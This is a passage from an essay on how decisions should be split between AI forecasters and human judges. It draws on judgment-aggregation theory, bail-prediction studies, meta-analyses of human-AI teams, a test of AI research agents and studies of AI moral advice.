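The patient's overall risk is about 5.6%, but a doctor who sees only "reflux" and looks up its risk will find 0.1%. Humpherys and Jones distinguish two mistakes. The label leaves out how likely the other causes are, and the doctor then treats a patient who probably has reflux like one who definitely has it.

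Suppose the doctor requests a scan, and the patient's insurer pays for scans when the risk is at least 2%. This patient qualifies, but an automated rule will refuse the request if it lists only the diagnosis code for reflux. A rule that pays only when a serious cause is more likely than not will also refuse it, because the three serious causes have a combined probability of 30%.

The mistake in this example can happen even if everyone does their own part well. The AI is right that reflux is the most likely cause, and the insurer is right that people with reflux rarely need the scan. The mistake comes from combining the two judgments, so someone responsible for only one of them could easily miss it. This is a good reason to have someone check the whole process, though that person might only need to check it once, when the hospital and the insurer connect their systems. Humpherys and Jones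 propose safeguards for developers, regulators and insurers, such as requiring developers to state exactly what each output means.

Reporting all five probabilities is safer but doesn't remove the need for judgement. The 5.6% is correct only if the AI's probabilities are right and this patient faces the usual risk from each cause. A frail patient might be much more likely than most to die of a clot in the lung, and the total would not reflect that.

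### Dietrich and List's theorem

Suppose the experts keep their value judgements out of their forecasts and report everything they should. Giving each of them the final say on one part can still cause trouble, for reasons of logic alone. Franz Dietrich and Christian List (2007), in *A Liberal Paradox for Judgment Aggregation*, illustrate this with a committee that has to judge three statements about global warming. Half the members are experts on emissions, so the committee lets them settle whether emissions are above a critical threshold. The other half are experts on the climate, and they settle whether emissions above the threshold would lead to warming. The committee has also agreed to respect any unanimous judgement. The members think as follows:

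| | Emissions are above the threshold | If they are, there will be warming | There will be warming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emissions experts | True | False | False |
| Climate experts | False | True | False |
| Committee | True | True | False |

Each group's views are consistent, but the committee's are not. It accepts that emissions are above the threshold and that this would lead to warming, yet it unanimously denies that there will be warming.

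Dietrich and List prove that the problem is general. A person has a right over a statement, in their sense, if the group accepts the statement exactly when that person does. Two statements are connected if accepting or rejecting each of them is compatible with some set of other statements under discussion, but doing both is not. In the example, one can consistently deny that there will be warming and accept either of the first two statements, but not both. If every pair of statements under discussion is connected like this, no procedure can always give consistent results and also meet three conditions:

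- It works whatever the members think, as long as each member has a consistent view on every statement.
- At least two members each have a right over at least one statement.
- The group accepts whatever its members unanimously accept.

The proof generalises the table. It uses two connected statements, with a different person having rights over each, and a set of other statements that is compatible with either one but not with both. If each person accepts their own statement and everybody accepts the others, the group has to accept all of them, which is inconsistent. The same result holds when groups have the rights instead of individuals.

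The theorem also covers rights that have nothing to do with expertise. Dietrich and List adapt an example from the economist Amartya Sen, in which Lewd and Prude each own a copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. Each has the right to decide whether he reads it. Lewd wants both of them to read it, and Prude wants neither to. But they agree that if Lewd reads it, Prude should too, because Lewd would enjoy shocking Prude, and Prude would want to know what Lewd had been exposed to. Respecting both rights means Lewd reads the book and Prude doesn't, which is the one combination they both want to avoid.

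The surgery decision has the same form as the committee's. Suppose a third patient, C, would accept surgery if the chance of recovery were above 70%. The AI correctly puts C's chance at 80%, but its developers have told it to recommend surgery only above 85%. C has seen a neighbour die after the same operation and thinks the chance is about 50%. The hospital uses the AI's estimate of the chance and lets C decide how high it has to be.

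| | The chance is above 70% | If it is, operate | Operate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | True | False | False |
| C | False | True | False |
| Hospital | True | True | False |

Both reject surgery, but the two answers the hospital asked for imply that it should operate.

### Ways out of the conflict

Dietrich and List describe three ways to keep the rights without overruling a unanimous judgement. One is to give people rights only over statements that aren't connected. This would work for people whose lives were entirely separate, but not for C's operation, because both the chance and C's attitude to risk bear on whether to operate. A formula that combines the two answers avoids the conflict only because nobody is asked whether to operate, so it gives up on unanimity about the conclusion.

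Another solution is for someone to defer. If C accepts the AI's 80%, C will also accept surgery, and the judgement against it will no longer be unanimous. Dietrich and List show that one deferring member is enough. That member could also be a doctor who takes the chance from the AI and the attitude to risk from C. The doctor will conclude that the hospital should operate, and the hospital can then adopt the doctor's views as a whole. So a judge of the whole can remove the inconsistency without being the best at either part.

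The remaining option is for someone to abstain. If the AI reports 80% and has no view about whether to operate, C is the only one who rejects surgery. This is a second reason to follow Jeffrey's advice, since an AI that reports only probabilities can't contribute to a misleading consensus.

If nobody defers or abstains, the group has to limit somebody's rights or overrule a unanimous judgement. Dietrich and List leave this choice open. They think it depends on how much we value freedom compared with democratic agreement if the rights exist to protect people's freedom, and on which procedure is more likely to find the truth if the rights are based on expertise about facts.

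In the global-warming case, the answer depends on how much better the experts are at their own subject. Suppose each group is right 90% of the time on its own statement and 60% of the time on the other group's, their errors are independent, and each of the first two statements was initially as likely to be true as false. When the groups disagree about emissions, the emissions experts are then right six times out of seven (0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36 against 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06). The climate experts are right equally often when the groups disagree about the effect of emissions. The probability that both statements are true is therefore 6/7 × 6/7, or about 73%, so there will probably be warming even though every member denies it. If the experts were right only 70% of the time on their own subject, the probability would fall to 37%, and the committee would have less reason to ignore its members' agreement.

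Unanimous agreement usually carries weight because people have reached the same conclusion from different evidence. Here each group reaches it by making a mistake about the other's subject, and the agreement would disappear if they trusted each other. A committee should ask why its members agree before giving their agreement much weight.

C's case is different because C's refusal is both evidence about what would be best and a bar to operating, even if C is refusing because of a mistake about the odds. The hospital should tell C about the AI's 80% estimate and its record, then ask again. But suppose C had left written instructions to operate if the chance was above 70%, and was now unconscious. C's guess about the odds should then count for very little, and the hospital would have good reason to operate.

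### What a judge of the whole has to know

One objection to a separate judge is that someone who understands none of the parts can only defer to the experts. A formula could have done everything the doctor did to resolve C's case. Departing from the experts' answers without understanding them will probably make the result worse, and a judge who knows enough to correct the experts starts to look like another expert.

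Part of the reply is that a judge can know a lot about an answer without being able to produce it. Humpherys and Jones give an example from breast imaging, again with invented numbers. An AI gives a scan a 70% chance of being in the category "probably benign" and a 30% chance of being in a more suspicious one. But 90% of the scans it was trained on were in the "probably benign" category, compared with only 60% at the clinic that now uses it. Correcting for this difference lowers the chance that the scan is in that category from 70% to 28%, and raises the patient's risk of cancer from 2.5% to 4.6%. A judge who can't read a scan could still know that the clinic sees an unusually high share of suspicious cases, and could ask whether the AI's figures allow for that.

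A judge of the whole should be able to get answers to several questions of this kind:

- What outcome does the figure describe, and for which patients?
- How often have such forecasts been right, and could anyone have noticed if they were wrong?
- Which mistakes did the people behind the forecast try hardest to avoid?
- What does the judge know about this case that the forecast leaves out?

Answering the third question requires the experts' cooperation. Douglas wants them to state openly how they weighed the possible mistakes, because outsiders can't work it out for themselves. She also suggests some signs of bias that outsiders can look for: experts don't change their views when new evidence arrives, can't describe any evidence that would change them, or have suppressed results they didn't like. When the forecaster is an AI, its developers have to supply the answers. Sullivan argues in *Inductive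 risk, understanding, and opaque machine learning models* that greater inductive risk calls for more thorough validation and more transparency. An AI that helps decide on surgery should therefore meet a higher standard than one that schedules appointments.

A judge can sometimes make good use of a dispute between experts without being able to resolve it. An official with no training in toxicology can't tell whether dioxin has a safe threshold. But if toxicologists explain that the evidence fits both views, the official can settle the remaining question of values, which is whether needless regulation or needless cancer would be worse.

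Still, the official can't take over every such choice. Pathologists have to classify each borderline slide as they reach it, and Douglas accepts that experts can't make all their uncertainties visible to the public. So however the decision is organised, experts will still make some of the moral choices. But a judge of the whole can set a general policy on borderline cases and ask how much the result would change under a different policy.

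The judge of the whole doesn't have to be a professional either. In B's case, the judge can be B, who knows about the wedding, has the right to refuse and can ask the doctor what the AI's figure means. For a decision to close schools, it could be an elected government with scientific advisers. These judges have the standing to decide even if they lack the special knowledge that Plato wanted in a statesman. But standing doesn't make their decisions accurate. If they can't say what the forecast left out or why it might be wrong, they have no good reason to replace it with their own guess.

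## Whether being best at one part makes a judge best overall

All four positions depend partly on how often different judges get whole decisions right. As the example of the 100 patients showed, the best forecaster can make more or fewer mistakes overall than a weaker one. The result depends on how big each judge's errors are and how the parts combine.

### How errors add up

In the surgery case, surgery is right if the chance of recovery, plus a correction for facts that aren't in the records, is greater than u, the value the patient puts on life without surgery. The table gives invented figures for each judge's typical error on each of these three parts (the standard deviation of its errors over many patients). Suppose that each judge's errors on different parts are independent, and that no judge tends to guess too high or too low.

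| Who judges | Technical part | Contextual part | Moral part | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.27 |
| Doctor alone | 0.15 | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| The better judge of each part | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.12 |

The totals are smaller than the sums of the parts because an error in one part sometimes cancels an error in another. To get a total, we square the three errors, add the squares and take the square root. For the AI, this is √(0.05² + 0.10² + 0.25²), or about 0.27.

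The AI's typical forecasting error is a third of the doctor's, but the doctor does better overall. Squaring the errors gives the largest one most of the weight, so the AI's poor judgement of u outweighs its good forecasts. Perfect forecasts would reduce its total error only from 0.274 to 0.269.

Surgery is right for patients whose correct result is 0.15. If the errors follow a bell curve, the AI would wrongly refuse surgery to about 29% of these patients and the doctor to about 21%. Dividing the decision would lower this to about 10%.

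The AI does better than the doctor overall once its moral error falls below about 0.147, even though the doctor's moral error is only 0.10. At that point the AI is still worse than the doctor at two of the three parts, but its more accurate forecasts compensate for this.

Dividing the decision does best here, but passing figures from one judge to another can introduce new mistakes, such as deducting twice for living alone. Division still does better than the doctor as long as these mistakes add a typical error below about 0.14. This limit is generous because the doctor is a poor forecaster. If the doctor's forecasting error were 0.08 instead of 0.15, the limit would fall to about 0.06.

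### Bias and linked errors

These results change if a judge tends to err in one direction. Suppose a doctor's forecasts are always 0.10 too low, and the doctor also always guesses u 0.10 too low. The first mistake counts against surgery and the second counts in favour of it, so they cancel and the doctor decides correctly. If the hospital then replaces the doctor's forecast with an accurate one from an AI, only the second mistake remains, and the decisions get worse because the doctor will recommend surgery to some patients who shouldn't have it. Asking patients for u would remove the second mistake too, so a hospital that brings in a better forecast has a reason to check the other parts at the same time.

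Errors can also be linked because the same attitude affects two parts. A surgeon who loves operating may overestimate the chance of recovery and underestimate u in the same patients. If the doctor's errors on these two parts always moved together in this way, they would act like a single error, and the doctor's total would rise from 0.18 to 0.25, almost as high as the AI's. Getting the chance from one source and u from another keeps the errors from being linked this way, which is an advantage of division even when neither source is more accurate than the doctor. The advantage disappears if one source influences the other, for example if patients state u after reading an AI's overly cheerful account of life after surgery.

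### Decisions that fail if one part fails

In some decisions, nothing in one part can make up for an error in another. A prescription fails if the diagnosis is wrong, but even with the right diagnosis, the prescription fails if the patient has an allergy that nobody asked about, or finds the side effects unacceptable and stops taking the drug.

Suppose a specialist judge gets the three parts right with probabilities of 0.99, 0.80 and 0.60, and an all-round judge gets each of them right with a probability of 0.85. These figures are also invented. If failures on different parts are independent, the probabilities multiply:

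| Who judges | Calculation | Whole decision right |
|---|---|---|
| Specialist | 0.99 × 0.80 × 0.60 | 0.48 |
| All-rounder | 0.85 × 0.85 × 0.85 | 0.61 |
| The better judge of each part | 0.99 × 0.85 × 0.85 | 0.72 |

The specialist is almost perfect at one part and still gets more than half of the decisions wrong. As before, it could catch up with the all-rounder by raising its weakest part from 0.60 to about 0.78, even though the all-rounder would still be better at that part.

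If the all-rounder's failures are linked, dividing the decision may not help. Suppose the all-rounder fails on all three parts for the same 15% of patients, because their cases are difficult, and gets all three right for everyone else. The all-rounder then gets 85% of whole decisions right. Giving the diagnosis to the specialist would reduce this to about 84%, because the specialist's rare mistakes would mostly affect patients whom the all-rounder would have treated correctly.

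Bias has a different effect here than in the surgery case. If the specialist's failures on the third part all involve unusually cautious patients, those patients get a bad decision every time. But a hospital that noticed the pattern could send them to someone else, and the specialist would then get about 79% of the remaining decisions right, compared with the all-rounder's 61%. So to decide who should lead, a hospital needs to know which patients each judge makes bad decisions for, as well as each judge's overall success rate.

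### Bail in New York City

The arithmetic suggests that the best forecaster should also decide well when the decision is almost entirely a forecast. Bail decisions in New York are close to that. After an arrest, a judge decides whether the defendant waits for trial at home or in jail, and under state law must consider only the risk that the defendant will fail to appear in court. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017) used the records of 758,027 defendants arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013 to train and test a model that predicts this risk.

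Judges had released 48.5% of the defendants whom the model put in the riskiest 1%, and 56.3% of those released failed to appear. In a simulation, releasing the defendants with the lowest predicted risk would have cut failures to appear by 24.7% with the same number of people in jail, or jailed about 42% fewer people with the same rate of failures to appear.

Kleinberg and colleagues couldn't directly compare the model's decisions with the judges', because nobody knows what the jailed defendants would have done if released. They got around part of this problem by comparing lenient and strict judges, who heard similar cases because judges were assigned to days more or less by chance. They started with the defendants released by the most lenient fifth of judges, since those defendants' behaviour was on record, and asked which of them a stricter judge should have jailed. The stricter judges had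 jailed an extra 13.0% of all defendants and reduced failures to appear by 18.7%. Jailing people in order of the model's predicted risk would have achieved the same reduction with only an extra 6.3% jailed.

A harder problem is that judges might be pursuing aims that the model doesn't predict. A judge who releases a risky defendant so that he can keep his job may have made no mistake about the risk. Kleinberg and colleagues call this "omitted payoff bias", and it is the bail version of an AI that is right about the chance of recovery and wrong about u. They tested several aims that judges might have:

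- Judges might care more about violent crime than about missed court dates. But releasing people by their risk of failing to appear would also have reduced rearrests by 11.1%, and rearrests for murder, rape and robbery by 13.3%.
- Judges might be trying to avoid racial disparities. The model would have left the share of Black and Hispanic people in jail almost unchanged, at 90.1% compared with 88.9% under the judges. When Kleinberg and colleagues prevented it from jailing more people from either group than the judges had, it lost almost none of its advantage.
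- Judges might want to protect defendants' jobs and families, which the data didn't cover. Kleinberg and colleagues turned to an experiment from 1981, in which eight of 16 Philadelphia judges, chosen at random, received guidelines based on statistical predictions. Those judges changed their decisions to fit the guidelines more closely. Kleinberg and colleagues reason that they wouldn't have done so if they had already been achieving their aims.

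The first two tests are convincing because they measure outcomes directly. The Philadelphia test is weaker, since a judge might follow official guidelines to avoid blame while privately thinking the old decisions were better.

The study also casts doubt on the idea that people who see more of a case judge it better. Kleinberg and colleagues trained a second model to predict what the judges would decide, using only the recorded facts. Following its predictions would have led to better results than the judges' actual decisions did. So whatever judges reacted to beyond the records, such as a defendant's manner in court, made their decisions worse on average. *Toward a science of human–AI teaming for decision making* lists contextual understanding as a human strength, but the bail results show that people don't always use extra information well. The doctor's 0.08 for living alone is easier to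 defend than a judge's impression of a defendant, because it rests on a definite fact whose effect researchers could measure.

Kleinberg and colleagues chose bail because bail decisions should depend on little besides the forecast. They say it would be foolish to draw the same conclusion about sentencing, where judges also have to consider deterrence, retribution and remorse. Even for bail, their model does better than the judges whether the goal is fewer missed court dates or fewer prisoners, but the city still has to choose between those goals when it decides how many people to jail.

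Ashesh Rambachan's later study of New York bail decisions estimates that at least 20% of judges make systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct, according to Courthouse News. The true share could be higher, but the estimate suggests comparing an algorithm with particular judges, since the average may hide some who predict misconduct well.

### From a good forecast to a good outcome

The bail results come from a simulation that assumes judges would do what the model recommended. Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, argue that accurate predictions often fail to improve people's lives because organisations treat forecasting as the whole problem. They cite mixed results from several fields:

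- In hospitals, a widely used system for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, missed 67% of the patients who had it while setting off alerts for 18% of all patients. Death rates fell after another hospital system came into use.
- In education, an observational study of a system in Wisconsin that flags pupils likely to drop out found little or no benefit. But a six-year randomised trial at Georgia State University found that data-driven advising raised graduation rates by seven percentage points.
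- In job centres, a large trial gave some caseworkers a tool that recommended a programme for each jobseeker. The caseworkers largely ignored it.

The Wisconsin and Georgia results concern different systems and pupils of different ages, so comparing them can't show why the results differed. But a school can't work out what would help a student just from a forecast that the student will drop out, and the Georgia trial tested a way of advising students, not just a forecast. Similarly, in medicine, an AI could be the best judge of which patients will deteriorate without being any good at choosing their treatment.

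Pretrial detention in New Jersey fell sharply after the state began using algorithmic risk assessments in 2017. But Liu and colleagues warn that such tools often come with other reforms, so it is hard to tell how much the tools contributed.

### How well people decide with an AI's help

If neither judge is best at everything, the obvious solution is to let a person make the final decision using the AI's output. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines the results of 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that tested people alone, AI alone and the two together. It reports differences as Hedges' g, which is roughly the gap between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores. A g of 0.5 is a medium difference.

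On average, people working with AI did much better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23). The combination beat both when people were better than the AI (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54).

One set of experiments used the same procedure on different tasks, with AI that was 73% accurate on each. People spotting fake hotel reviews got 55% right alone and 69% with the AI. People identifying birds got 81% right alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust the AI.

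If that is right, the doctor in the surgery case, who forecasts less accurately than the AI, will probably be bad at noticing when the AI's forecast is wrong given the recorded evidence. That gives the doctor another reason to correct the 0.80 only for facts the AI lacks.

In more than 95% of the human-AI combinations, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's suggestion. Only three experiments assigned people and AI separate subtasks in advance. In those experiments, the combinations did better on average than the stronger party alone (g = 0.22), but the 95% confidence interval ran from −0.42 to 0.87, so the result is compatible with either a gain or a loss.

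Newer experiments with generative AI show much the same pattern. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier review. Combinations of people and AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (g = −0.35), though only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons could be used to test the second result.

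This time, dividing the work was associated with better results on both measures. This gives some support to assigning each part to its best judge, but the evidence is not yet strong. Vaccaro and colleagues describe the analysis as exploratory because experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways. They themselves checked only 30 papers at each stage of the automated process.

Practice may also matter. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reanalyses the 74 papers behind the 2024 results and points out that in most of the experiments, people got no feedback on whether their decisions were right. Combined results were somewhat better in the experiments that gave this feedback. AI explanations were associated with gains when people also got feedback and with losses when they didn't. Outcomes can test a doctor's forecasts but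 not the doctor's guesses at u, so practice may improve the technical part of the doctor's decisions more than the moral part.

Most of these experiments scored people against a known answer or a fixed measure of quality, so they are better evidence about how people use AI within the technical part than about whole decisions like A's. They also compared the combination with whichever judge turned out to be better, which a hospital doesn't always know in advance.

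### When to use, ignore or yield to an AI

In 2026, researchers proposed two mathematical explanations of why combining human and AI judgement so often disappoints. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, start from the value of information, which is how much a piece of information would reduce one's expected losses if one used it perfectly. If H is what the doctor knows and A is the AI's output, the value that the AI adds is

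v(A given H) = v(A and H together) − v(H).

The value an AI adds to a doctor's judgment can be very different from its value alone. Suppose 1% of patients have a disease, and treatment is worthwhile only if the chance of having it is above 50%. The doctor and the AI each have separate evidence that multiplies the odds by 20. Either piece of evidence alone raises the chance to only about 17%, which is too low to justify treatment. Together they multiply the odds by 400 and raise the chance to about 80%, which is high enough.

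People don't use information perfectly, though, so Amin and colleagues subtract a penalty for misuse. They focus on the mistake of counting the same evidence twice. Suppose a scan raises a doctor's estimate of the chance that a patient has a disease from 50% to 80%. An AI that has read the same scan also reports 80%. If the doctor treats this as independent confirmation, the estimate rises to 94%, although there is no new evidence. If the treatment is worth its side effects only above 90%, the doctor will wrongly choose to treat the patient, even though the AI's answer was correct.

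Who should decide then depends on how much of the AI's information the person already has, and on how good the AI is:

| Overlap in information | Best arrangement as the AI improves |
|---|---|
| Low | The person uses the AI, then the AI decides alone |
| Intermediate | The person ignores the AI, then uses it, then the AI decides alone |
| High | The person ignores the AI, then the AI decides alone |

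In every row the AI eventually takes over, because its information keeps improving while the person goes on double-counting. Amin and colleagues point out that people can delay this by learning to use AI better.

The model also assumes that the person and the AI are trying to minimise the same losses. An AI that assumes a u of 0.60 for everyone isn't minimising A's losses, so the last stage in the table supports deferring to the AI's estimate of the chance of recovery more than to its decision about the operation.

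*Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (Byun and Wilder, 2026) shows that even a perfectly rational person can have trouble benefiting from an AI. Byun and Wilder consider a decision-maker who knows how the AI's predictions relate to their own but not exactly how accurate the AI is, as when a scientist asks a language model to predict the result of an experiment that nobody has run. They ask when such a person can be sure that using the AI won't make their decisions worse.

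For numerical predictions, the answer depends on whether the AI and the person tend to make the same mistakes. If the AI's predictions are at least somewhat related to the truth and its errors don't tend to match the person's, there is always a safe way to benefit from it. If the errors do tend to match, the person can be sure of a benefit only if

γ < δ × (share of the variation in the person's predictions that is error).

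γ is the most that the two sets of errors might vary together, and δ is the least that the AI's predictions might vary with the truth. If δ is 0.5, a person whose predictions are 40% error can tolerate a γ of up to 0.20, but a better forecaster whose predictions are only 10% error can tolerate only up to 0.05. When γ is half its limit, the guaranteed benefit is three-quarters smaller than it would be if γ were zero.

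Byun and Wilder compared predictions by people and language models about future events and social science results, and found that their errors tended to match. Asking the models to focus on factors that others might have missed reduced this overlap but didn't reliably remove it. Agreement between a doctor and an AI is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, because both may be making the same mistake.

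The difficulty arises because the person doesn't know how good the AI is. If they knew exactly how its predictions related to the truth, any new information in them would help. A hospital with a long record of an AI's forecasts and their outcomes is much closer to knowing this than a scientist asking an AI about an untried experiment.

### Good engineering and poor research

Long projects test whether an AI that is very good at the technical steps can also make the choices that connect them. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when new data differ from the data a model was trained on. The agents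 used Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of AI usage per paper and access to powerful computers. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the results as if they were conference submissions.

The agents did all the engineering. They searched the literature, fixed broken computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. The original authors still rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. They thought the agents' first ideas were reasonable and much like their own, but the agents had tested those ideas on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets and abandoned them too soon. One agent had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both agents stopped with more than half of their AI budget unspent.

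One failure can ruin a research paper, just as it can a prescription. If the data can't support the conclusion, it doesn't matter how well the code runs. The agents could ask another AI to review their drafts, and it never recommended acceptance in 15 rounds of revision. Its reviews contained many of the criticisms that the human experts later made, but the most serious ones appeared among many minor complaints, and the agents gave them similar weight. They could identify individual faults but didn't see which ones ruined the paper, so they added caveats and narrowed their claims when they should have started again.

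The agents failed at choosing good data and knowing when to give up, which are technical skills. The failures weren't moral, and they didn't come from missing facts about a particular patient. So being excellent at some technical tasks doesn't guarantee being good at others, even when values aren't involved. Kirgis and colleagues had earlier asked a similar agent to build and release an iPhone app, and it succeeded, probably because most of the job was engineering.

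Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. Kirgis and colleagues also acknowledge that some of the team were already known for doubting that AI would soon improve itself without human help. They repeated one project with a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and saw similar failures. They plan to test newer systems, including Opus 5 and Fable 5.

Before the experiments, Kirgis and colleagues asked collaborators who work on AI research, evaluation and policy what would go wrong. Most correctly expected the agents to take shortcuts that a skilled researcher wouldn't. But nine of the 11 who answered a question about technical errors expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix, which didn't happen. Even well-informed people can be wrong about which part of a job an AI will do well, so a hospital would need to test an AI on each part of a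 decision before assigning it any part.

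## Whether an AI could be the best judge of the moral part

A hospital can test an AI's forecasts by waiting to see which patients recover. Testing it on the moral part is much harder, but important. In the earlier table of errors, the AI did worse than the doctor mainly because of its typical error of 0.25 in judging u, the value a patient puts on life without surgery. If that error fell to 0.05, the AI's total error would fall from 0.27 to 0.12. This is about the same error as when the hospital gave each part to its better judge, even though the AI would still know less than the doctor about the patients' lives.

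If the AI then also became the best judge of the contextual part, the main remaining objection to its leading would be the one from standing. So anyone who opposes an AI's leading only because it is bad at values has an objection that would no longer apply if the AI got better at them.

### Judging, acting and analysing

The philosopher Julia Driver defends the idea of moral expertise in *Moral Expertise* (2014), and she thinks some disputes about it arise because people mean different things by the term. *Why Moral Expertise Needs Moral Theory* (Cholbi 2018) describes the three kinds of expert Driver distinguishes. Expert judges are especially good at reaching correct moral judgements, expert practitioners act better than most people, and expert analysts have more insight into the nature of morality. Similarly, a fluent speaker, a grammarian and a poet can all be experts in French without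 having each other's skills.

An AI could explain what Kant would have thought about A's operation and still be bad at judging whether A should have it. The surgery decision mainly requires good judgment, though acting well would matter more if the AI could start treatment by itself. Driver also holds that people are experts only in a particular domain and only compared with particular others. So an AI might be an expert on informed consent compared with a medical student but not compared with the hospital's ethics consultant.

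Cholbi thinks a moral expert must meet two conditions. The expert must know much more about right and wrong than ordinary people, who mostly already know that they shouldn't lie or break promises. Other people must also be justified in trusting the expert's advice. He adds that the expert's knowledge has to be about what is right, not what people believe is right.

The moral part of the surgery decision involves both kinds of knowledge. An AI trained on thousands of patient interviews might become very good at predicting u, and the hospital could check its predictions by asking the patients. But those checks would not show whether the AI was right about whose answer should count when A and A's family disagree.

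### Whether anyone can test a moral judge

In *A plea for moral deference*, Gopal Sreenivasan describes the most basic objection to deferring to moral experts, that there aren't any, and calls it mistaken and confused. The objection is appealing, though, because outcomes can't confirm a moral judgement the way they can confirm a forecast.

Cholbi's own view makes experts even harder to identify, because he thinks they have to know the correct moral theory. If utilitarianism is correct, and people should do whatever produces the most good overall, a moral expert has to accept it and use it in giving advice, and the same goes for Kant's theory if Kant was right.

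This seems too strict for a hospital. Utilitarians and Kantians can usually agree that a surgeon shouldn't operate on a patient who refuses, and a reliable judge of such cases would be useful even without knowing which theory explains them.

The objection also makes medicine look more certain than it is. Experts can disagree about the facts, as the pathologists in the dioxin study did, and whether a treatment has succeeded can depend on the patient's values. If doctors can be experts despite this, the lack of a decisive test doesn't rule out moral experts. But a bad moral judge is less likely to be found out than a bad surgeon, because a long run of unexpected deaths can expose the surgeon.

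People who disagree about morality can still agree on some partial tests of a moral judge. A good judge should give the same answer when only irrelevant details change, give a different answer when something important changes, and get the easy cases right. Failing these tests is a bad sign, but passing the first proves little. For example, an AI that assumes a u of 0.60 for everyone is perfectly consistent but wrong about A.

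### Whether to defer on moral questions

Some philosophers object to moral deference even when the expert does know better. Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, give the example of someone who believes that eating meat is wrong only because a friend or a priest said so. This seems odd, while believing a physicist about states of matter does not. According to explanations they cite from the literature, deferring may limit people's moral growth, keep them from contributing to their moral community, or be inauthentic or unvirtuous. Landes and colleagues think deferring to a language model is especially inappropriate because it produces likely text without concern for the truth.

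Most of these objections are about what deference does to the person who defers. They have some force when A is deciding about A's own life, but less when A is unconscious and the doctor has to work out what A would have wanted, because getting the answer right for A matters more than the doctor's moral growth. The doctor also remains responsible for the treatment after taking advice about it.

People can also learn from an adviser without deferring to it. Landes and colleagues distinguish believing something because the adviser said it from believing it because the adviser's reasons are good. If an AI tells the doctor that a u of 0.60 doesn't reflect how much A fears dying, the doctor can ask A whether that's true. *Large language model attributes and perceived moral agency of artificial moral advisors* reports a similar view among scholars who want such systems to help people reflect instead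 of giving them verdicts. Using an AI this way avoids most of the problems with deference, but makes it an adviser rather than the leader.

### Blind ratings of moral advice

Several studies have compared moral advice from people and from AI by asking raters who didn't know which was which. For *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (2024), Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues asked 68 students in an introductory philosophy course to explain why each of ten acts was or wasn't wrong. The acts included robbing a man at gunpoint and wearing a T-shirt to a funeral. The researchers then picked the best student answer about each act and paired it with GPT-4's first answer.

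They then asked 286 American adults to compare the answers on ten qualities. Only seven guessed that an AI had written any of the answers. On the whole, participants found GPT-4's answers more intelligent, fair, trustworthy and virtuous than the students', though not more compassionate. Of the ten acts, the average participant sided with GPT-4 on about two more than with the students.

In the example that Aharoni and colleagues print, both the student and GPT-4 said that the robbery was wrong, so the raters had to choose between two explanations of the same verdict. That tells us little about how GPT-4 would do when the verdict is in doubt. GPT-4's answers were also longer, averaging 405 characters compared with 324. A reply in the same journal, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* (2025), attributes the AI's high ratings to the wording of the answers.

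Dillion, Mondal and colleagues (2025), in *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise*, used harder questions and a stronger human competitor. They took 50 moral dilemmas from The Ethicist, the New York Times column in which the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah advises readers, and had 900 people rate his advice and GPT-4o's. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, the raters thought GPT-4o's advice was more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than Appiah's, and about equally nuanced. GPT-4o also used more moral and positive language than Appiah, which may explain some, but not all, of its advantage.

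In *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026) tried to make the styles more alike by giving GPT-4 one of Appiah's replies to imitate. They used 20 dilemmas published in the column after GPT-4's release, so the model was unlikely to have seen Appiah's answers in training. Their 187 raters included business students and a panel of academics and clergy. Raters who scored one piece of advice at a time gave GPT-4 and Appiah usefulness scores that did not differ significantly. Those who saw both preferred GPT-4's advice 57% of the time. The academics and clergy preferred it 55.5% of the time, but only 11 of them made this comparison, so their result could easily be due to chance.

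Even people who think about ethics for a living didn't find GPT-4's advice clearly worse than Appiah's. But they were rating how useful the advice was, and useful advice can still be wrong. High ratings are good evidence of good moral judgement only if the raters can recognise good advice, and people who could do that reliably would have less need of an adviser.

### What people trust and what persuades them

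How much people trust moral advice also depends on who they think it comes from. *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian* (Myers and Everett, 2025) reports four studies with 2,604 participants. In the first, 1,008 people in the UK read about dilemmas such as whether to divert poisonous gas away from six patients and into a room where it would kill one soldier. They then read advice described as coming from either a human expert or an AI. Some of the advice appealed to the greater good, and some to the principle that killing is simply wrong.

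Participants trusted the AI less than the human even when the two gave the same advice. They were also less willing to rely on it in future and blamed people more for following it. Even when they agreed with the AI, they expected to disagree with it in future more often than with a human adviser. *A moral Turing test* found a similar effect using older models. People agreed more with moral justifications they believed a human had written, whoever had written them.

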